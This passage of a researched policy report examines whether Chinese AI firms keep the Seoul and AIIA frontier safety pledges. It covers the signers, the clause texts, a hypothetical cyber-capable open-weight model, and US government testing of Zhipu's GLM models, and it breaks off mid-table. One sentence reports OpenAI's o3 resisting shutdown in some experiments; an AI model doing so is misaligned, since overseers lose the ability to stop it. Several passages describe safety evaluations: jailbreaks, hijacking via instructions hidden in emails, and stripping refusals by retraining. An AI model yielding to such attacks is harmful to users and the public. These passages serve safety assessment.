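# How durable are Chinese AI companies' voluntary frontier safety commitments?

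## Which Chinese companies made safety promises, and to whom?

At least seventeen Chinese companies have publicly promised, in two pledges, to manage the risks of the AI systems they build. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (usually called the Seoul Commitments), at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. An industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), published the second, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (AIIA Commitments), in December 2024. Three companies signed both. Neither pledge is law, and a company that breaks one faces no fine. How long the promises last depends a good deal on which companies made them and who would notice if those companies stopped keeping them.

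### Frontier models, open weights and safety frameworks

The Seoul Commitments concern "frontier" AI. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, gives the summit's working definition as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. The threshold therefore rises whenever someone releases a better model, and a company whose best system trails the leaders by some months could argue that it has no frontier model.

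A trained model is a very large file of numbers, known as parameters or weights. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it. Others, including many of the Chinese ones, publish it as an open-weight release, so anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. Nobody can undo the release, because the copies are out of the developer's reach, and users can retrain a copy to remove its refusals. The developer therefore has to carry out any safety promise about such a model before releasing it. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk that the Chinese pledge's drafters published in the same month as the pledge, warns that a flaw in a widely used open model can spread quickly across many countries, and that governments will find rules for such models easier to write than to enforce.

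A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for measuring severe risks and deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. A risk threshold is the level of risk at which those rules require action. The best-known frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Each Seoul signer without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government stressed in its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that the companies had also agreed to hold a model back altogether in the extreme case.

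### Zhipu signs at Seoul

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series. China had sent a delegation led by a vice minister of science and technology to the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and had signed its closing declaration, as DigiChina noted in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. Sixteen companies, only one of them Chinese, signed the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024. The others included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, France's Mistral and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

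That company was Zhipu AI, which Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded in Beijing in 2019 as a spin-out from Tsinghua University. It has used the name Z.ai abroad since 2025. Its main product is the GLM (General Language Model) family, whose weights it publishes. At the time of the summit it was a sizeable firm in China but not well known elsewhere. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) ranked it third in market share among Chinese providers of language models to businesses.

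In the press release, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, wrote that artificial general intelligence could transform many aspects of life and that with it came "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". He said developers should make it a priority to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards. He did not mention thresholds, frameworks or halting a model, which were the core of what his company had just signed. Most of the other executives in the release were equally general, so his omission is weak evidence about Zhipu in particular.

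Zhang's later conduct is slightly stronger evidence that the Seoul commitment was more than a diplomatic courtesy. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the statement, checked eight leading developers for signatures. Its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists Zhang as the only corporate leader among them who signed. Some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of their executives had. Zhang's signature was personal and doesn't commit his company to anything.

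It is unclear why no other Chinese firm signed in May 2024. Singer says the pledge's creators had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and therefore cautions against reading their absence as lack of interest. Singer does not name the companies or give their reasons.

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the change when the British government updated its list, which also added the American firms Nvidia and Magic. MiniMax, whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent, makes chatbots with invented characters and models that handle several kinds of media. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former Google and Microsoft executive, founded 01.AI to build open language models. These additions brought the list to twenty companies, three of them Chinese. They are the last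 change in the update history of the pledge's official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). DeepSeek, which had become world-famous only weeks earlier, did not join, and neither did Alibaba or Tencent.

### The industry pledge and the bodies behind it

By then China had its own pledge. The institutions involved form a hierarchy with a ministry at the top, and knowing them is necessary to understand what kind of promise it is.

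The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large research institute that advises the government and has tested AI products since 2018. CAICT manages the AIIA, whose members include private companies and academic institutions, as Elmgren and Guest (2024) explain in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Although the AIIA is an industry association in form, CAICT acts as its secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from AI Frontiers, calls the AIIA a part of CAICT.

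CAICT had been preparing for about a year. In December 2023 it began setting up a safety governance committee within the AIIA. In March 2024 it joined Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, in asking companies for examples of good practice in managing frontier risks, and in April it launched a safety benchmark for language models through the alliance. The Seoul Commitments followed, and in July the Communist Party's leadership decided to build a system for supervising AI safety. CAICT's December report, mentioned above, described the Seoul Commitments, including the promise to set thresholds and to stop when risks are too great, and the voluntary commitments that the White House had gathered from American companies. CAICT argued in the report that legislation is slow and that industry self-discipline tools can respond faster to a technology that changes this quickly.

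Seventeen companies endorsed the AIIA Commitments on 24 December 2024, the date given in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Singer believes the Seoul text directly inspired the commitments, because some of the wording is identical. He sees this as typical of Beijing, which often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in its own political vocabulary, before or alongside joining the international one. CAICT's report supports his view by showing that the institute knew the Seoul text well, so the Chinese pledge's lighter treatment of thresholds was probably deliberate.

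A third institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had founded. It is a network without a large staff. The founding members that Concordia AI lists are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. None is a commercial developer. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relation to the government is unclear.

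The industry pledge has since moved under CnAISDA's name. At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Yu Xiaohui and representatives of other member institutions released a revised, slightly longer version, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 Framework). It adds material on international cooperation and the misuse of frontier AI to the December 2024 text. In its announcement, republished by the Chinese security site Secrss (2025), CAICT promises further work with "signing companies" but doesn't name them.

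### The seventeen signers

The December 2024 list names its signatories, but some may be hard to recognize in the English version. In the copy of China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) held by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu, its registered name, and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, and it is unclear whether that signature binds the rest of the company, including the teams that train its models.

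| Company | Best known for | Also signed the Seoul Commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | GLM language models | Yes, May 2024 |
| MiniMax | Multimedia models and character chatbots | Yes, February 2025 |
| 01.AI | Open language models | Yes, February 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight reasoning models | No |
| Alibaba | E-commerce, cloud services, Qwen models | No |
| Tencent | WeChat, games, Hunyuan models | No |
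| Baidu | Search engine, Ernie models | No |
| ByteDance (as Volcano Engine) | TikTok, Doubao chatbot | No |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment and AI chips | No |
| Ant Group | Payments | No |
| iFlytek | Speech recognition | No |
| SenseTime | Image recognition | No |
| Megvii | Image recognition | No |
| 4Paradigm | AI software for businesses | No |
| 360 | Security software | No |
| China Mobile | Mobile network; state-owned | No |
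| China Telecom's AI arm | Telecoms and AI services; state-owned | No |

Every Chinese signer of the Seoul Commitments also signed the domestic AIIA pledge, so the two together still cover seventeen firms. Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments first, while MiniMax and 01.AI joined them about six weeks after the AIIA pledge. Several of the seventeen do not compete at the frontier of language models, and a promise about frontier risks is easy to make for a company that sells face recognition or antivirus software. The state owns China Mobile and China Telecom's AI arm, so their promise to an institute under a ministry is close to a promise within the government.

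Investors and the press in China use the name "AI tigers" for six start-ups that rose quickly on the strength of large language models. Three of them, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are on the AIIA list, but Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan are not. Moonshot's absence is the most notable because, Singer reported, by January 2025 it had released a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1. A company missing from the list may still have signed later, since the AIIA headed it "first companies to sign".

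### No penalty, no inspector, and two audiences

Both pledges are voluntary in that companies choose to sign them, no inspector checks compliance, and nobody can fine a company for falling short. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul Commitments but said in the UK government's press release that they would obviously need regulation alongside them. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Concordia AI called the AIIA Commitments the strongest collective position on safety that China's AI industry had taken, but noted that they lack binding enforcement.

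The pledges differ more in whom they were made to. The Seoul signers made their promise to the British and South Korean governments and, through them, to the public. Those governments have little power over a company in Beijing. But the central promise is to publish something, so anyone can check online whether Zhipu has done it, and a failure may somewhat hurt its reputation with foreign customers and researchers.

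The AIIA signers answer, in practice, to CAICT. It asked them to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, encouraged them to share how they assess risks, and planned to compile examples of good practice from the replies. This request is the closest either pledge comes to a reporting duty, but a company can meet it without telling the public anything. Companies can also register for CAICT's safety tests and earn a certificate, but *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, found that CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports. Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the domestic pledge particular weight in a country where industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. Chinese developers have good reason to keep the ministry's goodwill, whatever they think of the pledge itself.

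CAICT was also writing for foreigners. The Chinese version of the 2025 Framework describes commitments to self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of society. The official English version, which Secrss printed alongside it, has "the international community" instead of "society".

Large Chinese internet companies sign pledges of this kind fairly routinely, so any single signature is weak evidence of conviction. In July 2026, for example, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 others signed one on how AI agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). But in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry pledge on self-discipline, and Singer says this work became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The companies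 that signed in December 2024 therefore had some reason to expect that parts of the new pledge would also become a basis for binding rules.

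## What do the promises require?

Companies that signed either pledge promised to test their models before release. Only the Seoul signers also promised to set limits on risk in advance, publish them, and hold back any model whose risks they cannot keep within those limits. The AIIA signers promised more about data, servers and open-source releases, but their pledge does not require them to hold back a model.

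### The Seoul Commitments

The UK government's published text lists existing good practices, then sets out eight numbered clauses. The practices include red-teaming, in which both a signer's own staff and outsiders attack a model to find its faults. Signers also agree to protect unreleased weights from theft, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and tell the public what their models can and cannot do.

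The numbered clauses are more demanding. Under clause I, signers must assess a frontier model's risks throughout its life. This assessment is required before deployment, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. It should cover what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse.

Clause II, the central one, requires each signer to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The company must then check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so. It must also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. According to a note at the end, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a general promise not to release dangerous models is not enough.

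Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from trusted parties, including, where appropriate, its "home government", meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Zhipu, the Seoul text therefore gives the Chinese government a role, but only as an adviser. The thresholds should also fit any relevant international agreements that the home government has joined. On the summit's second day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but China was not among them, as Freshfields noted. Any thresholds those countries agree on would not apply to a Chinese signer through this clause unless China joined them.

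Clause III requires signers to explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or guarding its unreleased weights. Clause IV requires them to set out in advance what they will do if that fails, and to continue developing or deploying the model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below the threshold. In the extreme case they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Because the promise covers development as well as release, keeping a dangerous model in-house satisfies it only if doing so brings the risk below the threshold. The company makes that judgment itself, and no outside body has to confirm it.

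The other four clauses support the first four. Signers promise to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk (V) and to assign roles and sufficient resources to the work (VI). They also promise to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments (VII), except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share those details with trusted parties, again including the home government as appropriate. Clause VIII asks signers to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their compliance, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet it by saying so.

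The only fixed date in either pledge is the February 2025 summit in France, by which companies were due to publish a safety framework. According to the UK government's press release, the thresholds were due by then too. The UK government's note on the late addition of MiniMax and 01.AI mentions no extension, so on a literal reading the two companies had three days to publish their frameworks.

Signers may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change and give reasons. A company could use this to improve a poor threshold or loosen an inconvenient one. The pledge has no expiry date or minimum term. The companies behind the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) said they intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Neither the Seoul signers nor the AIIA signers made any such statement.

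### The AIIA Commitments

The Chinese pledge has six commitments, each a short paragraph. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives them in English.

The first promise is about organisation. Signers agree to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams, and manage risk throughout development and deployment. They also agree to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", a subject the Seoul text does not mention, and to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines".

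These baselines are the closest thing in the pledge to the Seoul thresholds. The Chinese text of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the revised version of the pledge, calls them 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, or "safety risk baselines that fit actual needs". The English version of this sentence hardly changed from December 2024, so the Chinese wording was probably the same then. The English word "realistic" suggests a standard that a company can reach, while the Chinese phrase suggests one suited to the company's circumstances and doesn't specify whether the needs are those of the business or the public.

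"Baseline" (基线) is also a weaker word than "threshold". In security work, a baseline is usually a minimum standard of protection, and the word does not imply that a company must stop if it falls short. The drafters could have used the stronger term 风险阈值 ("risk thresholds"), which CAICT used for the Seoul Commitments in its December 2024 report. A company could still write a baseline that works as a threshold, but the pledge does not require it to.

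The second commitment is the most concrete. It requires signers to have expert teams red-team their models before every release or update. For large models, the tests give priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These mostly test whether a product is reliable enough for its customers. The list does not include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and signers do not have to bring in outside testers.

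The third and fourth commitments concern ordinary information security. Signers promise to check for poisoned training data, which someone has tampered with to corrupt the model, and to encrypt operational data and control who can see it. They also promise to run regular simulated attacks on their own infrastructure and prepare an incident response plan with clear responsibilities. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", which helps explain why one pledge covers both dangerous models and leaking databases. The 2025 English translation uses "security and safety" in most places where the 2024 translation had only "safety".

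The fifth commitment, on transparency, is slightly firmer in Chinese than in English. The English version commits companies to "provide clear information" about a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations, while the Chinese version uses the verb 公开披露, "publicly disclose". Companies also promise to disclose their safety measures and to inform the public of potential risks through documents such as model descriptions and service agreements. The sixth commitment is to research the risks of new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and to share the findings.

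### What changed in the 2025 Framework

The 2025 Framework keeps the first five commitments almost word for word, rewrites the sixth and adds a seventh.

Under the new version of the sixth commitment, signers are to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to "prevent potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios". The Chinese verb, 防范, is closer to "guard against" than to "prevent", so a company could reasonably claim to have complied even if some abuse occurred. Neither the Chinese nor the English version defines "high-risk scenarios". The drafters probably had in mind dangers like nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which CAICT's 2024 report named among the misuses that could threaten all humanity.

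The drafters removed the line about bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in agents and robots to make room for misuse. That line was the pledge's only mention of anything like loss of control. CAICT still addressed the subject in a January 2026 report, which described experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests and warned that future systems might not share core human interests. In November 2026, CAICT and 19 other organisations launched a separate pact on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. One deals with internal oversight of autonomous systems, and several others deal with connecting agents to each other and using them in more industries.

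In the seventh commitment, on international cooperation, companies promise to take part in global discussions of AI safety, share experience of managing risks, and support public education and skills training to narrow the gap between countries. This commitment is easy to keep, because a company can make a fair start by sending a speaker to a conference and running a training course.

It is also unclear whom the new wording binds. Companies made the promises in the 2024 text, but according to the opening of the 2025 text, the members of CnAISDA launched it, and CnAISDA's founding members include no commercial developer. CAICT's January 2026 report counts 22 signers of the original AIIA Commitments but gives no count for the 2025 Framework, and it sorts the companies' disclosures under the original six headings. The misuse clause may therefore be an aim that CAICT is promoting but that the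 companies have not yet promised to meet.

### The texts side by side

The table compares the main duties. The 2025 changes are in the AIIA column, and "none" under "Deadline" means the pledge sets no calendar date.

| Duty | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments and 2025 changes | Could an outsider check it? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and test | Assess risks before deployment, and "as appropriate" before and during training; red-team with staff and outsiders | Red-team before every release or update | Only if the company publishes its tests | None |
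| Set limits on risk | Define thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | Define "realistic" risk baselines | Seoul: yes, by reading the framework. AIIA: only if the company chooses to publish its baselines | Seoul: February 2025. AIIA: none |
| Reduce risk | Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds | Outline measures for identifying and mitigating risk | The plan, if published; the effect only by testing the model | Seoul: February 2025 for the plan. AIIA: none |
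| Halt | Do not develop or deploy if the risk cannot be kept below the thresholds | No such duty | A release is visible, but the company's risk estimate may not be | None |
| Open-source releases | No specific duty | Take "appropriate" measures | Partly: anyone can test published weights, but "appropriate" has no definition | None |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased weights; invest in cybersecurity | Encrypt data, control access, simulate attacks, plan for incidents | Hardly, without access to company systems | None |
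| Responsibility | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Appoint a leader and specialised teams | Only if the company discloses them | None |
| Transparency | Publish a framework and report on its use, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks | Yes for whether something is public; no for whether it is complete | Seoul: February 2025 for the framework. AIIA: none |
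| Research | Give priority to societal risks | 2024: bias and uncontrollable agents. 2025: misuse in high-risk fields | Partly, from publications | None |
| International cooperation | Work toward sharing information | 2025 only: join dialogues and share experience | Yes, but almost any activity counts | None |

The AIIA pledge does not specifically require companies to publish baselines, but its general promise to disclose safety measures could cover them. CAICT, which runs a website for companies' disclosures, encourages that reading by listing risk baselines among the subjects that companies have reported on. In January 2026, CAICT still described testing whether the disclosures are true as something the industry could do in future, perhaps with help from third parties.

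### How similar are the two pledges?

Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw a "strong resemblance" between the two pledges, and AI Frontiers reported that the Chinese text closely mirrors the Seoul one. Both sets of signers promise to red-team their models, manage risk throughout a system's life, describe what their models can and cannot do, make somebody responsible for safety, research new risks and use AI to help with the world's problems.

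Most of this common ground, however, comes from the list of good practices at the start of the Seoul text. Clauses II and IV, on thresholds and halting, have no equivalent in the Chinese pledge. Some of the shared material, such as internal and external red-teaming, was already in the American companies' 2023 White House pledge, which CAICT also knew. Even if the Chinese drafters borrowed from Seoul, as Singer believes, they could have found much of the same material in the American pledge, so the borrowing is weak evidence that they agreed with the parts that were new in Seoul.

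Singer acknowledges the gap, describing the Seoul Commitments as fundamentally about red lines and the Chinese ones as more thorough on data, infrastructure and open source. He suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it welcomed AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic had done lasting damage. This is plausible, though CAICT clearly did not object to holding a system back. Its December 2024 report advises organisations to consider delaying or cancelling deployment when a high-priority risk would have a large effect on a particular use and is hard to reduce in the short term. It also advises them to measure the risk that remains after safeguards and compare it with the level they consider acceptable to decide whether a system is ready to deploy.

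This is close in substance to clause IV of the Seoul Commitments, but CAICT offered it as management advice, to be weighed by costs and benefits, and left it out of the text it asked companies to sign. The omission matters for the promises' durability because a company can ignore the advice without breaking its commitments.

In a January 2026 report, CAICT describes the Seoul Commitments only as a promise to complete specified tests before release, and does not mention thresholds or halting. By that description, the two pledges would be nearly the same. But in the same report, CAICT also advises developers to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example.

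In some respects the AIIA Commitments are stricter than the Seoul Commitments. The Seoul Commitments apply only to frontier models, so they require nothing of a company without one. The AIIA Commitments apply to AI models in general and require red-teaming before each update as well as before the first release. A hospital or bank that buys a Chinese model below the frontier may benefit more from the AIIA promises on data and incident response than from a threshold for catastrophic risk. For severe risks, though, the AIIA Commitments are much weaker, because a company could keep every promise in them and still release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous.

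### An invented case: a model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose a Chinese lab is about to publish the weights of a new model. In the final tests, the model finds unknown flaws in common server software and writes working attack code for people with little training. The lab has taught it to refuse such requests, but an engineer removes the refusals by retraining a copy over a weekend. A filter on the lab's servers blocks most of the dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

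In the first case, the lab has signed the Seoul Commitments and published a threshold under which a model is intolerable if it enables an unskilled person to carry out a serious attack on essential services. Under clause I, the lab has to consider how well its safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. People routinely retrain open models to remove refusals, so the lab must assess the model without them, and that version is over the threshold.

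The lab therefore cannot publish the weights, because none of its safeguards would work once they were public. It may be able to sell access through its own servers if the filter, identity checks and monitoring together bring the risk below the threshold. It would then have to guard the weights closely, since a thief would get the unfiltered model. If selling access were also too risky, the lab could not deploy the model at all, and it could keep developing it only if it found safeguards that brought the risk back below the threshold.

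The lab has several ways to avoid this result. If other companies have much stronger models, it can deny that its own counts as a frontier model. It may also never have set a threshold for cyberattacks, in which case the promise to halt would not apply. That omission would be hard to reconcile with the duty to set thresholds for severe risks, but clause II does not name the risks. The lab could also raise its threshold after seeing the test results and publish its reasons. Outsiders could then see the change and its date, but they might not learn why the lab made it, because the lab may withhold details that would increase risk, such as a description of working attacks.

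If the lab has signed only the AIIA Commitments, its safety leader and specialised team must assess the finding and, if the lab's baseline covers cyberattacks, compare the finding with it. The lab has kept the second commitment by red-teaming the model before release, but it could also have kept it by testing the model on medical and legal questions without ever trying a cyberattack. The infrastructure commitment doesn't apply, because it concerns the security of the lab's own systems, not of systems the model might be used to attack.

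The best argument against publishing the weights rests on the promise to take appropriate measures for open-source releases. The safety leader could say that no measure is appropriate if one engineer can remove it in a weekend. A colleague who wanted to publish could answer that refusal training, a licence that forbids attacks and a written warning are normal in the industry. Nothing in the pledge settles the disagreement. CAICT observed in its January 2026 report that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models. The fifth commitment requires the lab to inform the public of potential risks. The lab could do that in a paragraph of the model's documentation, publish the weights the same day, and claim to have kept all six promises.

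The 2025 Framework would somewhat strengthen the safety leader's case. Attacks on hospitals or power grids are surely high-risk scenarios, and a lab that publishes a model knowing that its refusals can easily be removed would struggle to claim it had guarded against abuse. But the clause does not require those safeguards to succeed before a model is released, and the colleague could point to the same refusal training and licence.

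Neither pledge requires a lab to publish a model, so a lab that had signed both could keep both by withholding the weights. If it had signed only the domestic pledge, its clearest reason to wait would be CAICT's advice on delaying or cancelling deployment, which is not part of anything it signed.

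## Have Zhipu and the other Chinese signers of the Seoul Commitments kept them?

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework, and eight months later none had fulfilled the pledge. In the second half of 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax did begin taking some of the precautions that a framework is meant to ensure. Zhipu held back the weights of one model for eleven days while outsiders tested it, and MiniMax withheld some of another model's abilities from the public. Neither company is known to have set a threshold beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell what test result would have stopped either release.

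### The missing frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, about a month after the deadline, the list had entries for twelve signers. Six others had published nothing: the three Chinese companies, the American firm Inflection AI, France's Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. METR lists documents without endorsing their content, and xAI's was still a draft, so fewer than twelve signers may have kept the promise.

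Companies outside China also broke the promise, but less often. All three Chinese signers had published nothing, compared with three of the other seventeen, or five if IBM and Samsung count as failures. Zhipu had had almost nine months to comply. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only days before the deadline, but METR had documents from Nvidia and Magic, which joined on the same day.

In October 2025 AI Frontiers described compliance with the Seoul Commitments as patchy worldwide and said that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that had not signed at Seoul, had already given them an example to copy in July 2025, when it and Concordia AI published a risk management framework, along with the results of testing Chinese and foreign models against it. Writing such a framework in China was evidently possible, both technically and politically.

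The AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which compares eight leading developers, supports the same conclusion. Its indicator on risk governance compares the companies' frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which a developer should base its decisions to build or release a model on whether the risks are acceptable. The institute names frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from the three Chinese companies in the index, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The index leaves out MiniMax and 01.AI, and it uses the European code as its standard, which is more detailed than the Seoul text. Comparing documents also cannot show whether a company assesses risks privately, but this matters little here because the Seoul signers promised to publish their frameworks.

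The evidence for the following year is less direct. Zhipu's documentation for its August 2026 model contains no thresholds, and the press coverage of that release and of MiniMax's in December describes tests, delays and restricted access but no framework. DeepSeek did publish a risk policy around the start of December 2026, although it never signed at Seoul. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, describes that policy and MiniMax's restrictions but mentions no similar document from MiniMax. It seems unlikely that Zhipu or MiniMax published a framework that nobody noticed, since each had a good occasion to advertise one when it explained why it was holding a model back.

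### Outsiders test GLM-5.2

Because Zhipu has no framework, the best evidence of how it handles severe risks is what it does with each model. It released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). According to the assessment, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

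CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results leave out any filters that Zhipu runs on its paid service. CAISI warns that tests of that service might come out differently. Testing without those filters is reasonable for an open-weight model, because an attacker with a downloaded copy would not face them either.

In one test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, and still refused most when CAISI added a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) chosen as the most effective of 30 public ones. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

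By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test built on real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In each task, the model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when the user doesn't state a malicious aim. This is a serious weakness because a user who wants an attack can leave out the reason for wanting it.

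The other results were mixed. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored how readily and fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct, so the test shows little about how much the model would help someone make a weapon. GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI assistant will read. None of the publicly known attacks worked on it. When CAISI's own software developed attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

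CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place throughout, so it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (those with both harmful and legitimate uses) set by SaferAI, a nonprofit. This agrees with CAISI's ExploitBench result but not with CAISI's test of 30 requests, most of which the model refused. The two groups probably framed the tasks differently. If SaferAI also left out any malicious purpose, both sets of results fit a model that responds more to users' stated intent than to the task they request.

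CAISI notes that Zhipu had published no results on the model's cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Zhipu may have tested all three privately, but the Seoul signers promised to report publicly on how they were carrying out their commitments. The public learned about the safeguards from CAISI, an American agency, after Zhipu had released the weights.

Lack of money is a poor excuse for not writing a safety framework. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion, which had risen to about $65 billion by July, by CAISI's figures. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, but a company of that size can afford to write a document of a few dozen pages.

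Zhipu has a better defence for GLM-5.2, because the Seoul commitments on testing and halting apply only to frontier models and GLM-5.2 fell short of the frontier. When CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4 per cent of the possible steps towards a full attack, compared with 40.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, saw a similar gap in its simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step of an attack and then stalled. The institute treats this as weaker evidence than its narrower tests because it used few networks. Read literally, the commitments may not have required Zhipu to test GLM-5.2. Zhipu still had to produce a framework, because that promise had a deadline and did not depend on any one model.

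### The staged release of GLM-5.3

The defence was much harder to use two months later. On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights. According to its model card, the documentation that accompanies the weights, the new model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and all the gains come from further training. *GLM-5.3* reports that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during that training.

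Zhipu had wanted at least part of this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that Zhipu was still surprised because it had aimed to make the model better at finding flaws, and the model's ability to turn them into attacks grew well beyond that aim. The model card's figures are consistent with that account.

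| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best US model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in code and confirm them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
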